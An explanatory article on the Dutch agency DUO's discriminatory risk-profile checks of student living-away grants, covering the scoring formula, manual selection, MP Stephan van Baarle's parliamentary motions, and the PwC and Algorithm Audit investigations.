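# Stephan van Baarle and the discriminatory checks on Dutch student grants by DUO

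## How DUO chose students to check, and what journalists reported in June 2023

From 2012 to 2023 Dienst Uitvoering Onderwijs (DUO), the Dutch government agency that pays student grants and loans, used a points system to choose which students to check for misuse of the living-away grant (*uitwonendenbeurs*). This is a higher grant for students who do not live with their parents. In June 2023 journalists reported that nearly all the students whom 32 lawyers had defended against DUO had a migration background. In Dutch statistics, this means that a person or at least one of their parents was born abroad. A year later the government apologised for indirect discrimination, which occurs when a seemingly neutral rule disadvantages a protected group without objective justification.

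Stephan van Baarle, a Rotterdam politician who has sat in the House of Representatives since 2021, spoke on the affair in 2023 for DENK, a small party that campaigns for equal treatment. He asked for an outside investigation and co-signed the motion asking the government to stop the risk profiles. The House votes on such motions, but they do not bind the government. DutchNews' *Van Baarle quits as Denk leader in row over election candidates* (2025) reports that he gave up the party leadership in August 2025. He was leading DENK again by November 2026, when GeenStijl covered an interview with him in *ZIEN. Sven Kockelmann stelt alleen maar vragen aan DENK-leider Van Baarle*.

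### The grant and the search for misuse

The amount of the basic grant depends on whether a student lives with their parents. In the academic year that began in September 2023, students who did got €110.30 a month and those who didn't got €274.90, according to DutchNews' *Ethnic minority students more often accused of financial fraud* (2023). The Netherlands abolished the basic grant for higher education in 2015 and restored it in 2023, so in the years between, the checks fell mostly on students in senior secondary vocational education (mbo).

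Students who lived at home could once cheat easily by registering at another address, because the agency only compared that address with their parents' address. In October 2007, welfare-fraud investigators in the eastern region of Twente warned that they kept finding such cases but had no power to act on them. This early history comes from *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), a study that DUO ordered from Algorithm Audit, a foundation that tests algorithms for bias. Press coverage and parliamentary questions followed in the summer of 2009, and PwC found in *Onderzoek misbruik uitwonendenbeurs* (2024), its investigation for the education ministry, that these led to the checks.

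Ronald Plasterk, education minister until early 2010, wanted to introduce fines and put the burden of proof on students. He looked to the policing of childcare benefits for good practice, years before the childcare benefits scandal revealed that the tax authority had used discriminatory selection and wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters. The government first put misuse of the student grant at €27 million a year and later at €40–55 million, according to Erasmus Magazine's *DUO fraud investigators mostly catch students with migration background* (2023), the English version of the journalists' investigation. In 2012, a change in the law gave DUO new powers.

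### The risk score

The agency and the Twente investigators built the risk profile in a pilot. The agency proposed signs of misuse, the investigators tested them on real addresses, and both then refined the list. They relied on experience, common sense and patterns in lists of students, such as two families that each registered their child at the other's address. In 2010 DUO set the profile's weights using data on 934 students.

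The result was a formula with three criteria: type of education, age, and distance between the student's postcode and a parent's. Algorithm Audit gives it as

risk score = R1 × (R2 + R3).

R1 is a factor for the type of education: 1.2 for the lower vocational levels (mbo 1–2), 1.1 for the higher ones (mbo 3–4), 1.0 for higher professional education (hbo) and 0.8 for university. R2 is a number of points for the combination of age and distance. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, print the full set:

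| Distance to parents | Age 15–18 | 19–20 | 21–22 | 23–24 | 25–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same postcode, other address | 120 | 110 | 105 | 100 | 80 |
| Up to 1 km | 100 | 95 | 85 | 75 | 65 |
| 1–2 km | 95 | 85 | 75 | 65 | 60 |
| 2–5 km | 85 | 75 | 65 | 55 | 45 |
| 5–10 km | 75 | 65 | 55 | 45 | 35 |
| 10–20 km | 50 | 40 | 30 | 25 | 20 |
| 20–50 km | 35 | 25 | 20 | 15 | 10 |
| 50–500 km | 20 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 5 |

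R3 is a correction of 0 to 30 points, and is zero for most combinations of ages. It is based on the student's current age compared with the ages at which they left home and moved to their current address. A 26-year-old who left home at 18 and never moved again gets the full 30 points, which restores most of the points they had lost by getting older.

DUO sorted the scores into six categories: very high risk (80 to 180), high (60 to 79), medium (40 to 59), low (20 to 39), very low (1 to 19) and unknown (0). The unknown category was for students whose distance DUO could not work out, for instance because their parents had died.

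Two invented students illustrate the scoring. Sam is 18, follows an mbo level 2 course and lives with an aunt 800 metres from the parental home. Robin is 22, goes to university and rents a room 60 kilometres away. Neither has an R3 correction. Sam scores 1.2 × 100 = 120, which is very high risk, and Robin scores 0.8 × 15 = 12, which is very low risk.

Most of that gap comes from distance. If Sam were at university, the score would drop to 80, still in the top category. If Sam stayed on the mbo course but the aunt lived 60 kilometres away, it would drop to 24. The education factor can raise a score by at most half, while the points for age and distance range from 5 to 120.

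People wrote DUO's selection rule without machine learning, and it stayed as they wrote it, although DutchNews described the algorithm as "trained" on investigators' experience. Algorithm Audit found no self-learning algorithm and no artificial intelligence. Nationality and ethnicity were not inputs, and DUO did not hold data on migration background. The later investigations measured whether the criteria still worked as proxies, neutral-looking characteristics that correlate with a protected one and so can stand in for it.

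### From the score to the courtroom

A high score alone did not lead to a home visit, because far too many students had high scores. Just under 249,000 students were on DUO's list at the start of 2014. Based on the shares that Holstege and colleagues report, roughly 42,000 of them fell into the top two categories. Inspectors made 3,769 home visits that year, the most in any year up to 2023. Even if every visit had been to a high scorer, inspectors would have visited only about one in eleven of them.

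DUO staff picked the students to visit, and this manual selection mattered a great deal. A staff member got a list for one region and first removed students who were unsuitable for an investigation: couples, single parents, residents of a Salvation Army shelter, and students in student houses. DUO had excluded student houses since 2013, when it checked 366 students living in them in Groningen and found little misuse.

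The staff member then worked down from the highest score, but could depart from that order. The instructions told staff to pick out students in the top three categories who

- lived near their parents;
- lived with a family with small children, or with elderly people who were not relatives;
- had less than 12 square metres per resident, or an address that was not a dwelling;
- travelled more than an hour and a half each way to their course without being on an internship.

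Staff could pick a young student living with relatives ahead of others. The lists also showed them students' first names and surnames, which the formula did not include. The number of students they picked depended on the capacity DUO had agreed with outside investigation firms in each region.

Because DUO excluded student houses and couples and looked harder at students who lived close to home or with relatives, Sam ends up at the top of the list. Living with an aunt is legal and entitles a student to the grant. Gülsüm Çekiç, a lawyer who had supported several accused students, told the journalists that students from ethnic minorities are more likely to live with a brother or an aunt.

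Municipal enforcement officers or private firms made the visits. They looked for a bed, textbooks and clothes in the cupboard, and might ask the student which kitchen cupboard held the plates. If nobody was home, they could question the neighbours. The inspectors reported to DUO, whose staff decided each case.

DUO only had to make it plausible that the student lived elsewhere, while the student needed concrete evidence to overturn that. A student who lost had to repay the difference between the two grants and was usually fined. PwC noted that students had to send objections to DUO on paper, not online or by e-mail. They could then go to court, and after that to the Central Appeals Tribunal, the highest court for such cases.

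By mid-2023 inspectors had made close to 25,000 home visits, and DUO had found misuse in almost 10,000 cases. It had reclaimed €13.2 million and imposed €7.4 million in fines, which together averaged about €2,000 per case. About 6,000 students objected and a fifth of them won, according to DutchNews. Students won a quarter of the almost 1,500 cases that went to court.

### The reporting of 21 June 2023

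Three newsrooms worked on the story: NOS op 3, part of the public broadcaster NOS; Investico, a platform for investigative journalism; and the Higher Education Press Agency, which supplies university and college media. The press agency had been questioning DUO since 2021, and Investico had filed a freedom-of-information request. The newsrooms spoke to students, former inspectors, DUO staff, lawyers and academics.

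One mbo student, whom the journalists called Amir, lived with his aunt and uncle and worked three side jobs. Inspectors visited six times, always between nine and five, and never found anyone home. Two neighbours then told the inspectors that a Moroccan couple lived there with a young son and said they had seen nobody else. DUO reclaimed over €2,000 and fined him €1,000. One neighbour later stated that she had given wrong information because of the language barrier, but the court relied on the neighbours' first statements, and the Central Appeals Tribunal agreed.

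Zahra, also a pseudonym, had moved in with her brother because her Afghan mother worried about her reputation if she rented a room. Inspectors questioned her mother's neighbours, who said truthfully that they often saw Zahra there. DUO concluded that she lived with her mother, which cost her €13,000 in all. She won in court on procedural grounds, because one of the investigators had been a student on a work placement.

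Annelies Vredeveldt, who researches witness statements at VU Amsterdam, objected to the questions neighbours were asked. She said they may not recognise the person next door as a "student", and will name the people they see most if asked who lives there. "The word 'student' is not written on my forehead," Mohammed, an hbo student who drove a taxi at night, told Investico.

The former inspectors had seen real fraud. One man had shown them a nursery for twins and claimed that he slept on a mat on its floor. DUO staff described addresses where dozens of students were registered but only a few could fit. But one inspector was sure that she could tell a fraudster on sight ("You just feel it"), and recalled thinking, "I'll get you. I hate frauds." Because fraud only had to be plausible, not proven, it was hard for a student to rebut an inspector who felt that certain.

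### What 367 out of 376 measures

The best-known figure came from a telephone survey of lawyers. The reporters listed seventy lawyers who had litigated against DUO in the previous ten years and asked each how many such cases they had handled and in how many the client had a migration background. Thirty-two lawyers shared figures. Of their 376 cases, 367 (97.6%) involved a client with a migration background. News reports rounded this to 97% or 98%.

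The number covers only clients of those 32 lawyers, which means students who received a visit and an accusation, contested it, and had a lawyer willing to share data. Students with a migration background may have contested accusations more often than others, or gone to particular lawyers. Rachid el Bellaj of Tilburg said that the students with grant problems at his walk-in hour were "never someone with a Dutch name". The lawyers also classified their clients themselves. The count does not include the share of all grant holders with a migration background, so it has no baseline.

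The reporters found 1,463 lawsuits over the grant in those ten years, but their count of students' backgrounds covered only 376 of them. If no student in the other 1,087 had a migration background, the share of students in court who did would be 367 out of 1,463, or 25%. By the same reasoning, the minimum share is under 4% for the roughly 10,000 students whom DUO accused, and lower still for all those it checked. The true shares could be far higher, but this count cannot establish them. It was still a strong reason to investigate, because only nine of the 376 clients had no migration background, which is very lopsided for lawyers spread over the country.

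The education minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf (2023), blurred this distinction on the day of publication, when he told the House in *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* that the finding concerned 97 percent of students whose case comes before a judge. Two weeks later, in his written answers to two Socialist MPs, *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (Kwint, Leijten and Dijkgraaf, 2023), he said that he could not tell whether the 97 percent was right.

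DUO at first saw no reason to investigate. Its spokesperson, Tea Jonkman, called the overrepresentation remarkable but said that the agency selected on objective characteristics, kept no record of background and would not know how to examine the matter. She added that no complaints about it had come in through the courts or the ombudsman, though PwC later reported that a manual search of DUO's files had found only two cases in eleven years that contained a warning about profiling. DUO also told NOS that it had not formally evaluated its approach since 2012 and that the childcare benefits scandal had given it no reason to. A couple of days after its first reply, DUO changed its position. It wrote that the findings showed "a picture that DUO was not previously aware of" and that it would begin a systematic evaluation.

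## What Van Baarle asked for in June 2023, and what the minister accepted

Van Baarle had tabled several motions on government algorithms before the DUO story broke. In October 2021, Van Baarle, Den Haan and Simons asked the government in *Motie van het lid Van Baarle c.s* (2021) to have algorithms, including its own, checked for discrimination and arbitrariness. They also wanted existing regulators to have stronger powers to oversee algorithms.

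His motion of 29 March 2022 bears most directly on DUO. The ministries were then searching their own systems for discriminatory algorithms, and Van Baarle, Kathmann and Leijten (2022), in *Motie van het lid Van Baarle c.s*, asked for an external test of what the search found. Alexandra van Huffelen, the state secretary for digitalisation, wanted him to wait for a technical briefing and pointed out that outside organisations were already helping some ministries. Van Baarle replied that ministries got this help only if they requested it, and asked what would be wrong with letting experts check at the end whether anyone had missed something. Van Huffelen thought it too early to promise a test in every case and advised against the motion, according to the House's record of the debate (Tweede Kamer, *Digitale overheid, datagebruik en algoritmen, digitale identiteit*, 2022).

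The House rejected it on 5 April 2022. Two of the four governing parties, D66 and ChristenUnie, voted for it. The other two, VVD and CDA, voted against, as did SGP, JA21, PVV and FVD. The House also rejected a motion by Leijten of the Socialist Party (SP), co-signed by Van Baarle, to stop risk profiling without a specific suspicion until the government had cleaned up its data and done a human rights test. Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Digitale overheid, datagebruik en algoritmen, digitale identiteit* (2022) lists D66 among the opponents of Leijten's motion, though a D66 MP tabled the motion to stop DUO's risk profiles fourteen months later.

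That summer he had more success with a request for legislation. *Motie van het lid Van Baarle c.s* (Van Baarle, Leijten and colleagues, 2022) asked for a bill requiring government and companies to build in safeguards against discrimination by algorithms, and the House adopted it on 5 July 2022. On the same day the House rejected a motion by Bouchallikh, Van Baarle and Van Raan for an independent search for any discriminatory algorithms still in use in national or local government. The rejected motion warned that proxies such as postcode or income could lead to discrimination. The SP voted against it. Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Hoofdlijnendebat Digitale zaken* records Leijten's explanation that the considerations were sound but the research was already happening.

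In January 2023, Van Baarle asked the government to state in every decision whether it was based on an algorithm or risk profiling (Van Baarle, *Motie van het lid Van Baarle*, 2023). Before the vote, he softened this to a request to investigate how the rules could be changed to require it, and the House adopted the revised version on 24 January (Tweede Kamer, *Stemmingen moties Staat van de rechtsstaat*, 2023). He held back another motion, which called for a protocol on what to do when officials discover bias or discrimination in the government's own conduct.

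### DUO's model had already been through the search

The search that Van Baarle wanted outsiders to test resulted from the childcare benefits scandal. A motion by Marijnissen (SP) had asked the government to clean up tainted data, risk models and the use of nationality, and a motion by Klaver (GroenLinks) added ethnicity and place of birth. DUO took part, and in a progress letter from the interior ministry in May 2022, Van Huffelen named it among the larger units of the education ministry that should finish by 1 October (Ministerie van BZK, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2022).

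This search also covered the risk profile. Kwint and colleagues asked in June 2023 whether the ministry had examined DUO's algorithm under the Marijnissen motion, and Dijkgraaf answered that it had. He did not answer their question about why, in that case, it took investigative journalism to find the problem.

The likely reason is that the ministries were looking for personal data on origin, such as nationality, ethnicity and place of birth. They listed every use of such data and judged whether it was lawful and proper. DUO's formula used none of these data, so officials could clear it without finding out which students it selected. Dijkgraaf did not describe the examination, so this is an inference, but it fits the results. At the education ministry, six units used no data on origin or sex, five did, and one used such data in a risk model. The ministry considered all these uses lawful and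 proper, according to Ministerie van BZK's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2023).

DENK did not raise DUO's checks when the House's education committee submitted written questions about these results in March 2023. Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2023), which contains the questions and the May answers, shows that DENK asked about the Education Inspectorate's risk models for schools. DUO came up in a VVD question about recording people's sex unnecessarily.

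DENK did ask the right kind of question when it asked whether schools with many pupils from migration backgrounds were more likely to be inspected. The ministers replied that the inspectorate never gave a school a higher score because of its pupils' origin. But they conceded that problems such as staff shortages were concentrated in schools with a complex pupil population, so these schools had higher scores on average and were more likely to be selected. A neutral criterion can act as a proxy for origin in this way, and nobody in the consultation asked whether this happened at DUO.

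Several parties, including DENK, asked how the ministry had tested whether a use of data was "proper". The ministers said that officials had to consider what was socially acceptable, follow their professional intuition and treat people as they would want their own family treated. They also had to be open about using the data and have an objective justification for it. No unit had been in serious doubt, so none had consulted the Data Protection Authority or the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights.

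The external test took place even though Van Baarle's motion was defeated. Van Huffelen started exploring it in May 2022 and was still doing so in February 2023. The central government's auditors carried it out, and the interior ministry credited his motion in the letter that sent the House the results in December 2024, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (Ministerie van BZK, 2024). The auditors looked at how the ministries had organised the search. They found that ministries had taken steps to make it accurate and complete, but had tested for improper use in different ways. A test of that kind might well have missed DUO's risk profile even if it had come in 2022.

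### The debate of 22 June 2023

The education ministry's claim of lawful and proper use was still on the House's agenda when the news about DUO broke. MPs discussed the claim on the evening of 22 June, a day after publication, in a "two-minute debate", a short plenary debate in which they can table motions. Tweede Kamer's *Rechtmatig en behoorlijk gebruik afkomst- en seksegerelateerde indicatoren* contains the full exchange.

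Van Baarle opened by asking, "Are we dealing with a new benefits scandal?" He cited the 97% figure from the survey of lawyers and the use of a trainee on home visits, and said it all reeked of discrimination. Dijkgraaf had announced an independent external investigation the day before. Van Baarle welcomed it and said he wanted to give it direction.

His motion, number 234, asked for an urgent investigation of DUO's enforcement that would cover at least four points:

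- how the algorithm came about, whether anyone had validated it, and whether it discriminated in practice, directly or indirectly;
- how DUO managed its data, and whether it kept blacklists;
- whether the personal judgements and enforcement practices discriminated, and how the people under investigation were treated;
- in how many cases possible discrimination may have led to harm.

He also wanted the government to propose binding measures, on the basis of the findings, to correct any abuses directly and permanently.

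The point about personal judgements mattered because investigating only the formula would have left out the manual selection and the home visits. The motion's preamble stated that, according to the journalists, students with a migration background were accused more often because of the algorithm and the checks, but the survey of lawyers could not show what caused the pattern.

Van Baarle ended by asking whether it was true that there was no instruction to keep enforcement unbiased, and whether one could be issued as soon as possible. He also asked whether the minister would set up a reporting point for people who thought they were victims of biased treatment.

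Dijkgraaf answered the question about the instruction by saying that he had told DUO to select students at random, so he was giving it no other criteria. Van Baarle pointed out that enforcement officers and private firms would still be judging students at the door, where prejudice could enter whatever the method of selection. He asked for a uniform instruction, preferably by the time of the letter that Dijkgraaf had promised for July. The minister agreed to come back to this request and the reporting point in that letter.

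### From counting harm to asking whether anyone could count it

Dijkgraaf liked much of motion 234 but said it asked for slightly too much at the end. He did not expect to be able to isolate the effect of the algorithm and the process. If Van Baarle removed the count of harmful cases and the binding correction from the motion, Dijkgraaf would leave it to the judgement of the House, which in Dutch practice means he had no objection. Otherwise he would advise against it.

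Van Baarle offered a compromise on the count, but insisted that the investigation still address harm. He said people might have been wrongly branded as fraudsters because of a biased model and then not gone to court, or never objected at all. He suggested that the researchers could at least examine whether harm could be established. "Otherwise we are doing an investigation for nothing," he said.

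This argument addressed a real gap in the evidence: students who simply paid appeared neither in the lawyers' figures nor in those on objections.

Dijkgraaf could accept that change. The passage on correction troubled him more, because he thought it might imply some sort of compensation for specific people, which he said went "really much too far" for him at that moment. Van Baarle replied that he did not want to anticipate whether there had been harm, but wanted the government to be bound to fix the system if the investigation found something wrong with it. The minister still hesitated. It was ten to eleven at night and few parties were present, so the chair suggested a new text, and Van Baarle held the motion back until the vote the following Tuesday.

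Van Baarle and Van der Laan submitted the new text as motion 238 (*Gewijzigde motie van de leden Van Baarle en Van der Laan*, 2023). The preamble and the other three points stayed the same.

| | Motion 234, 22 June | Motion 238, 27 June |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Count the cases in which possible discrimination may have caused harm | Ask whether it is possible to determine the harm to groups of people |
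| Correction | Propose binding measures to correct abuses directly and permanently | Adapt the method if the findings give reason to |

An internal note for the minister, Ministerie van OCW's *Nto Kamerbrief naar aanleiding van aangepaste motie uit het Tweeminutendebat* (2023), explains why the education ministry preferred the amended wording. Officials were not certain that research could establish who had been harmed, and the new wording asked the researchers whether it could. They also thought the old passage on correction suggested that the government would have to redress the harm, which Dijkgraaf did not want to discuss before he had the findings. The new passage was clearly about DUO's method. The note advised him to leave the amended motion to the House.

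Van Baarle gave up quite a lot in the new wording. Researchers could satisfy the new point on harm by answering "no", and it covered groups rather than cases. The new request for correction also let the government decide whether the findings warranted any change. But motion 234 had never mentioned compensation, and he had accepted in the debate that his passage on correction was about the system. He kept an official question about harm, which the minister had at first asked him to delete.

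### Who stopped the risk profiles

Dijkgraaf made the decision to stop. At the start of his reply on 22 June, he said he wanted DUO to check students living away from home only through a random sample until further notice. Every student with the grant would have the same chance of selection, "without any other search criteria".

Van der Laan of D66 had asked for the same thing minutes earlier. Her motion, number 235, called on the government to use only random samples and stop using risk profiles until more was known about DUO's methods. Van Baarle and her D66 colleague Dekker-Abdulaziz co-signed it. Dijkgraaf acknowledged that his announcement anticipated a motion, and he left the decision on motion 235 to the House.

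Van Baarle's part in the suspension was to co-sign Van der Laan's motion, and the dates make it hard to say how much that motion contributed. In his letter of 5 July, Ministerie van OCW's *Brief de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2023), Dijkgraaf dated the suspension of the old practice from 21 June, the day before the motion was tabled. In a footnote, he described the suspension as carrying out the motion, which the House adopted on 27 June. So the minister acted before the vote and perhaps before the debate, and the House then backed his decision by adopting the motion.

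Dijkgraaf said random selection would "undoubtedly" be less effective, but was the most sensible option in the circumstances. Dekker-Abdulaziz had raised this trade-off in September 2022, when she asked the government for evidence on whether random selection could sometimes do as well as risk models. Van Huffelen replied in February 2023 that random samples might catch fewer people or require more staff, and that politicians and agencies had to discuss which risks they would accept. She gave no figures for how much a risk model added.

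### The votes of 27 June

The House adopted motions 238 and 235 with support from the same parties, ranging from the SP and GroenLinks on the left to the VVD, CDA, SGP and BBB on the right. Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Rechtmatig en behoorlijk gebruik van afkomst- en seksegerelateerde indicatoren* (2023) lists the supporters; PVV, JA21 and FVD were not among them. The VVD, CDA and SGP had voted down Van Baarle's external test in 2022 but now supported an external investigation. By then the minister had announced one himself.

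Westerveld of GroenLinks had less success with her proposal to move the burden of proof from students back to DUO. Her original motion, number 236, asked the government to do this when the basic grant returned. Dijkgraaf called this premature and advised against it. She reduced the motion to a request to consider, after the investigation, whether such a change would improve students' position. The House rejected that version, number 239. DENK and D66 voted for it, but the VVD, CDA and SGP, which had supported the other two motions, did not.

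Kwint and Leijten had asked about the burden of proof in their written questions, and Dijkgraaf promised to include it in a discussion of policy once the investigation was complete. No written questions by Van Baarle on DUO's checks are known. He questioned the minister in the debate.

### The answers in July

In his letter of 5 July, Dijkgraaf set at least six questions for the external investigators, which he said he had drawn up partly in response to the motion by Van Baarle and Van der Laan. The investigators had to examine how the system came about and whether it had been properly validated, whether it led or could lead to discrimination, how DUO handled data and whether it kept blacklists, and whether it was possible to determine any harm to groups.

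The minister made the question about discrimination more precise than the motion had. The investigators had to answer it separately for four steps: the scoring, the manual selection, the fieldwork and DUO's final decision. This would let them distinguish a biased formula from biased choices by staff. Van Baarle had also named the treatment of students during the checks, but that did not get a question of its own.

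The minister added two questions. The first was why it took journalists to alert a government agency to possible discrimination, especially after the childcare benefits scandal. Westerveld had asked him a similar question in the debate. The second was how to improve the objection and appeal procedures, including their accessibility.

Dijkgraaf conceded little on Van Baarle's own two questions. Van Baarle had hoped to hear in July that an unbiased instruction existed, but Dijkgraaf instead asked the investigators to what extent the instructions for the manual selection and fieldwork could be improved. He postponed a decision on the reporting point and promised to return to it once he had the findings.

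That week, the Data Protection Authority had started its own investigation of the checks. In December 2022, six months before the publications, DUO had asked the government's auditors to examine whether its checks complied with privacy law. The auditors' report was due that summer.

On 24 July Dijkgraaf confirmed that the external investigation would carry out motion 238. He also had to deal with around 120 cases that were already under way when DUO switched to selecting students by random sample. DUO had paused these cases. Some students were waiting for a decision after a home visit, others for a ruling on an objection or on a new application for the grant.

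He let DUO resume these cases. Students who had lost the living-away grant were receiving the lower amount while they waited, he argued, and without a decision they could not go to court. DUO also faced legal deadlines and possible penalty payments. The basic process stayed the same, for the sake of equal treatment, but he added some protections:

- DUO would contact students before deciding on the basis of a home visit.
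- It would hear students who objected informally by telephone, and take extra care with decisions based only on what neighbours had said.
- It would send reminders and telephone students who had applied again but had not supplied evidence.
- It would give students a chance to respond before imposing even a fine below €340.

These changes gave students a better chance to correct a mistaken report. They did not include the instruction for inspectors that Van Baarle had asked for. Dijkgraaf made the changes permanent and extended them to the higher-education students who would become eligible for the grant again in September. DUO would check those students by random sample too.

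## What the investigations found, and the dispute over the word indirect

On 1 March 2024 Dijkgraaf sent the House PwC's external investigation, which he had announced the previous June. He wrote that the investigation carried out the motion by Van Baarle and Van der Laan, and he concluded from it that DUO's checks had discriminated indirectly. On behalf of the cabinet, he apologised for the careless way the ministry and DUO had designed and maintained the checks, and for the disproportionate chance of a home visit for some groups, including students with a migration background.

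PwC held 52 interviews, mostly with current and former staff of DUO and the ministry, and studied about 3,500 documents. Two former ministry officials who had worked on the original plan against misuse refused to take part. Some of the early analyses no longer existed because their retention period had expired.

### The motion's four points

PwC found that no risk analysis lay behind the risk profile or the rules for manual selection, and that no expert inside or outside DUO had formally validated them. DUO's yearly reports to the ministry were mostly about money. They showed that DUO was moving fewer and fewer students back to the lower grant, which DUO took as a sign that the profile needed no changes.

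The motion also covered data management and blacklists. As far as PwC could establish, there were no blacklists. For data management, PwC relied on the government auditors' critical 2023 report, which found that DUO had never assessed the privacy risks of the checks, although European privacy law requires this for high-risk processing, and had not deleted or anonymised any data from them since 2011.

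PwC only partly answered the question about personal judgements and the treatment of students. A small group of DUO employees manually selected students, ordered the visits, decided whether there was misuse and imposed the fines. Colleagues reviewed each other's cases when someone felt the need. The instructions for manual selection were only a list of criteria, and PwC could not reproduce the choices staff had made. The inspectors had clear and complete guidelines for their visits, but PwC did not examine case files, so it could not determine how inspectors had treated students during them.

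PwC gave its least complete answer on whether anyone could determine the harm to groups. It said that determining this harm was a matter for bodies that can rule on the consequences of government action, and would require a study of individual files, which its assignment excluded. It did say the government could weigh the privacy risks, the excessive number of visits in some neighbourhoods, and the results of checks that DUO may have started on improper grounds.

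### Warnings from 2010 onwards

Dijkgraaf had also asked why it took journalists to alert DUO. PwC found that the ministry and DUO had received warnings before the journalists published.

In February 2010, while the risk profile was still being developed, officials knew that it mainly selected mbo students with surnames that did not sound Dutch. A handover document of 2 June 2010 included the remark that misuse turned out to be more common among minority groups, with students of Moroccan descent as the example. The remark was missing from the version for the 28 June meeting, and the ministry did not mention the matter in its progress reports to the House. In 2013, DUO's own team recorded "a certain bias" in the inspectors' reports.

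In 2022 Dijkgraaf asked DUO how it selected people for checks, and made clear that he meant more than the use of nationality. DUO answered in June that it saw no sign of criteria based on nationality. It added that it could not easily judge its own unconscious bias and that a third party should investigate. PwC found no evidence that such an investigation took place. Eleven weeks before DUO's answer, the House had voted down Van Baarle's motion for an external test.

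Doğukan Ergin, who spoke for DENK on the matter from 2024, asked the minister in the 21 March debate why he had not acted on DUO's answer. Dijkgraaf conceded that he could have pushed harder and said that events had overtaken him. According to Tweede Kamer's *Fraudebestrijding door DUO*, the record of that debate, he blamed the naive assumption that because origin was not an input, it could not be an output.

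### Neighbourhoods as a stand-in for students

PwC could not get data on the origin of individual students in time, so it used the share of residents with a migration background in each student's neighbourhood, for 2014 and for 2017 to 2022. It compared students in neighbourhoods where this share was at least 40% with all the others. About a quarter of students lived in such a neighbourhood.

PwC applied the 80% rule, which American government bodies have used since 1978, to decide when a difference was too large. At each step, it divided the chance of selection for students in other neighbourhoods by the chance for students in neighbourhoods with many migrants. If 3% of students in other neighbourhoods and 5% of those in neighbourhoods with many migrants went on to the next step, the result would be 60%. PwC treated any result below 80% as disproportionate.

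Manual selection failed this test in every year PwC examined. The risk score failed it in 2014, 2017 and 2022, and DUO's decision after the visit failed it only in 2014. PwC called it "plausible" that DUO had checked students in these neighbourhoods more often than the risk profile warranted, but said its data did not allow more certainty.

The method is crude because many students in such neighbourhoods have no migration background and many students elsewhere do. Such mixing usually makes a real difference look smaller. Algorithm Audit, which was investigating the same checks for DUO, considered postcode statistics too weak to rely on and waited for better data.

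### Whether the criteria predicted misuse

Algorithm Audit could already test whether the profile's criteria were related to misuse, because DUO had checked random samples of 387 students in 2014 and 293 in 2017. DUO found misuse in 3.6% and 3.8% of cases, about 25 students in total.

Age had no significant relation with misuse in either sample. Education had one in 2014 but not in 2017, which Algorithm Audit considered too inconsistent to base a profile on. Distance had a significant relation with misuse only in certain bands, such as up to 1 kilometre. Dijkgraaf told the House that distance seemed to have some predictive value only for students in higher professional education and at university. There were so few cases of misuse that the tests could detect only large differences, so they do not prove that age and education were useless, but DUO had no better evidence for these criteria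 while it used them.

Algorithm Audit nevertheless called the profiling effective, because DUO found misuse in 38.9% of its targeted checks in 2014 and 35.3% in 2019, roughly ten times the rate in the random samples. This comparison covers the whole process, including manual selection, so it does not show how much the profile contributed. But PwC's analysis of the same samples found that the risk score failed to flag 74% of the students who had misused the grant.

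The first report also showed that DUO had counted distance twice. Students registered in their parents' postcode area had risk scores 3.7 times the average in 2014, but their chance of a home visit was 8.3 times the average. Algorithm Audit thought the likely cause was the instruction to select students living near their parents, whose scores were already higher because they lived nearby.

### What the data on origin showed

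In May 2024 Statistics Netherlands supplied grouped data on the origin of more than 300,000 students. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) uses these data to show that the bias mainly affected students with a non-European migration background, meaning that they or a parent were born outside Europe.

These students made up 22% of all grant holders in 2014. Each criterion related to origin in its own way:

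- **Education:** They made up 63.3% of students at mbo levels 1 and 2, who got the highest factor, and 13.2% of university students, who got the lowest.
- **Distance:** Their share was 42.1% among students living up to 1 kilometre from their parents and fell steadily to 11.1% among those living more than 50 kilometres away.
- **Age:** They were older on average, with a share of 43.2% in the group aged 25 to 50. Older students got fewer points, so this criterion worked in their favour, but not by enough to cancel out the other two.

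Education had the strongest link with origin, but distance from the parental home could change a score far more, so distance may well have contributed more to the bias. The two criteria also overlapped. At mbo levels 1 and 2, the share of students with a non-European background was almost the same among those living near their parents (57.5%) and those living far away (53.5%), so distance was a proxy for origin mainly among other students.

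The next table shows the share of students with a non-European background at each stage of the process. The 2019 figure for all grant holders is calculated from Algorithm Audit's numbers.

| Group of students | 2014 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| All with the living-away grant | 22.0% | about 39% |
| High or very high risk score | 36.0% | 37.7% |
| Selected for a check | 63.2% | 69.1% |
| Misuse established by DUO | 86.3% | 75.8% |
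| Objected to DUO's decision | 85.2% | 79.3% |

In 2014, students with a non-European background were twice as likely as students of Dutch origin to get a risk score in the top two categories. In 2019 they were slightly less likely to. Many had been born outside Europe and were put in the "unknown" category because DUO did not know their parents' address. Children of non-European migrants were still overrepresented in the top categories.

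Manual selection added a large bias in both years. Students with a non-European background were 6.2 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to be selected in 2014, and 3.6 times as likely in 2019. The 2014 figure includes the effect of the score, but the ratio was still 5.5 among students whom the profile had already rated high-risk, so most of the disparity arose after the computer had scored them. In June 2024, answering questions from the MP Soepboer, Dijkgraaf acknowledged that human intervention had made the bias worse. He also wrote that the bias was apparently stronger than PwC's study had suggested and seemed to extend to the home visits.

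Algorithm Audit found no indication that individual officials were prejudiced, but this is weak reassurance because it did not investigate how the bias in manual selection arose. Staff skipping student houses and picking out students who lived with relatives could explain much of the bias. Staff could also see students' names, and nobody has measured how much that affected whom they selected.

Algorithm Audit also ran a clustering method that looks for groups with unusually high scores without using data on origin, and this confirmed the results for the risk profile. Holstege and colleagues used simulations in their 2025 paper to show how this method can mislead when an auditor has no data on origin to check the results against.

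The data also broadly support the journalists' survey of lawyers. In the four years that Algorithm Audit examined, 79% to 85% of the students who objected had a non-European background. The lawyers' figure was higher, at 97%, but it also included European backgrounds. DUO upheld objections equally often whatever the student's origin.

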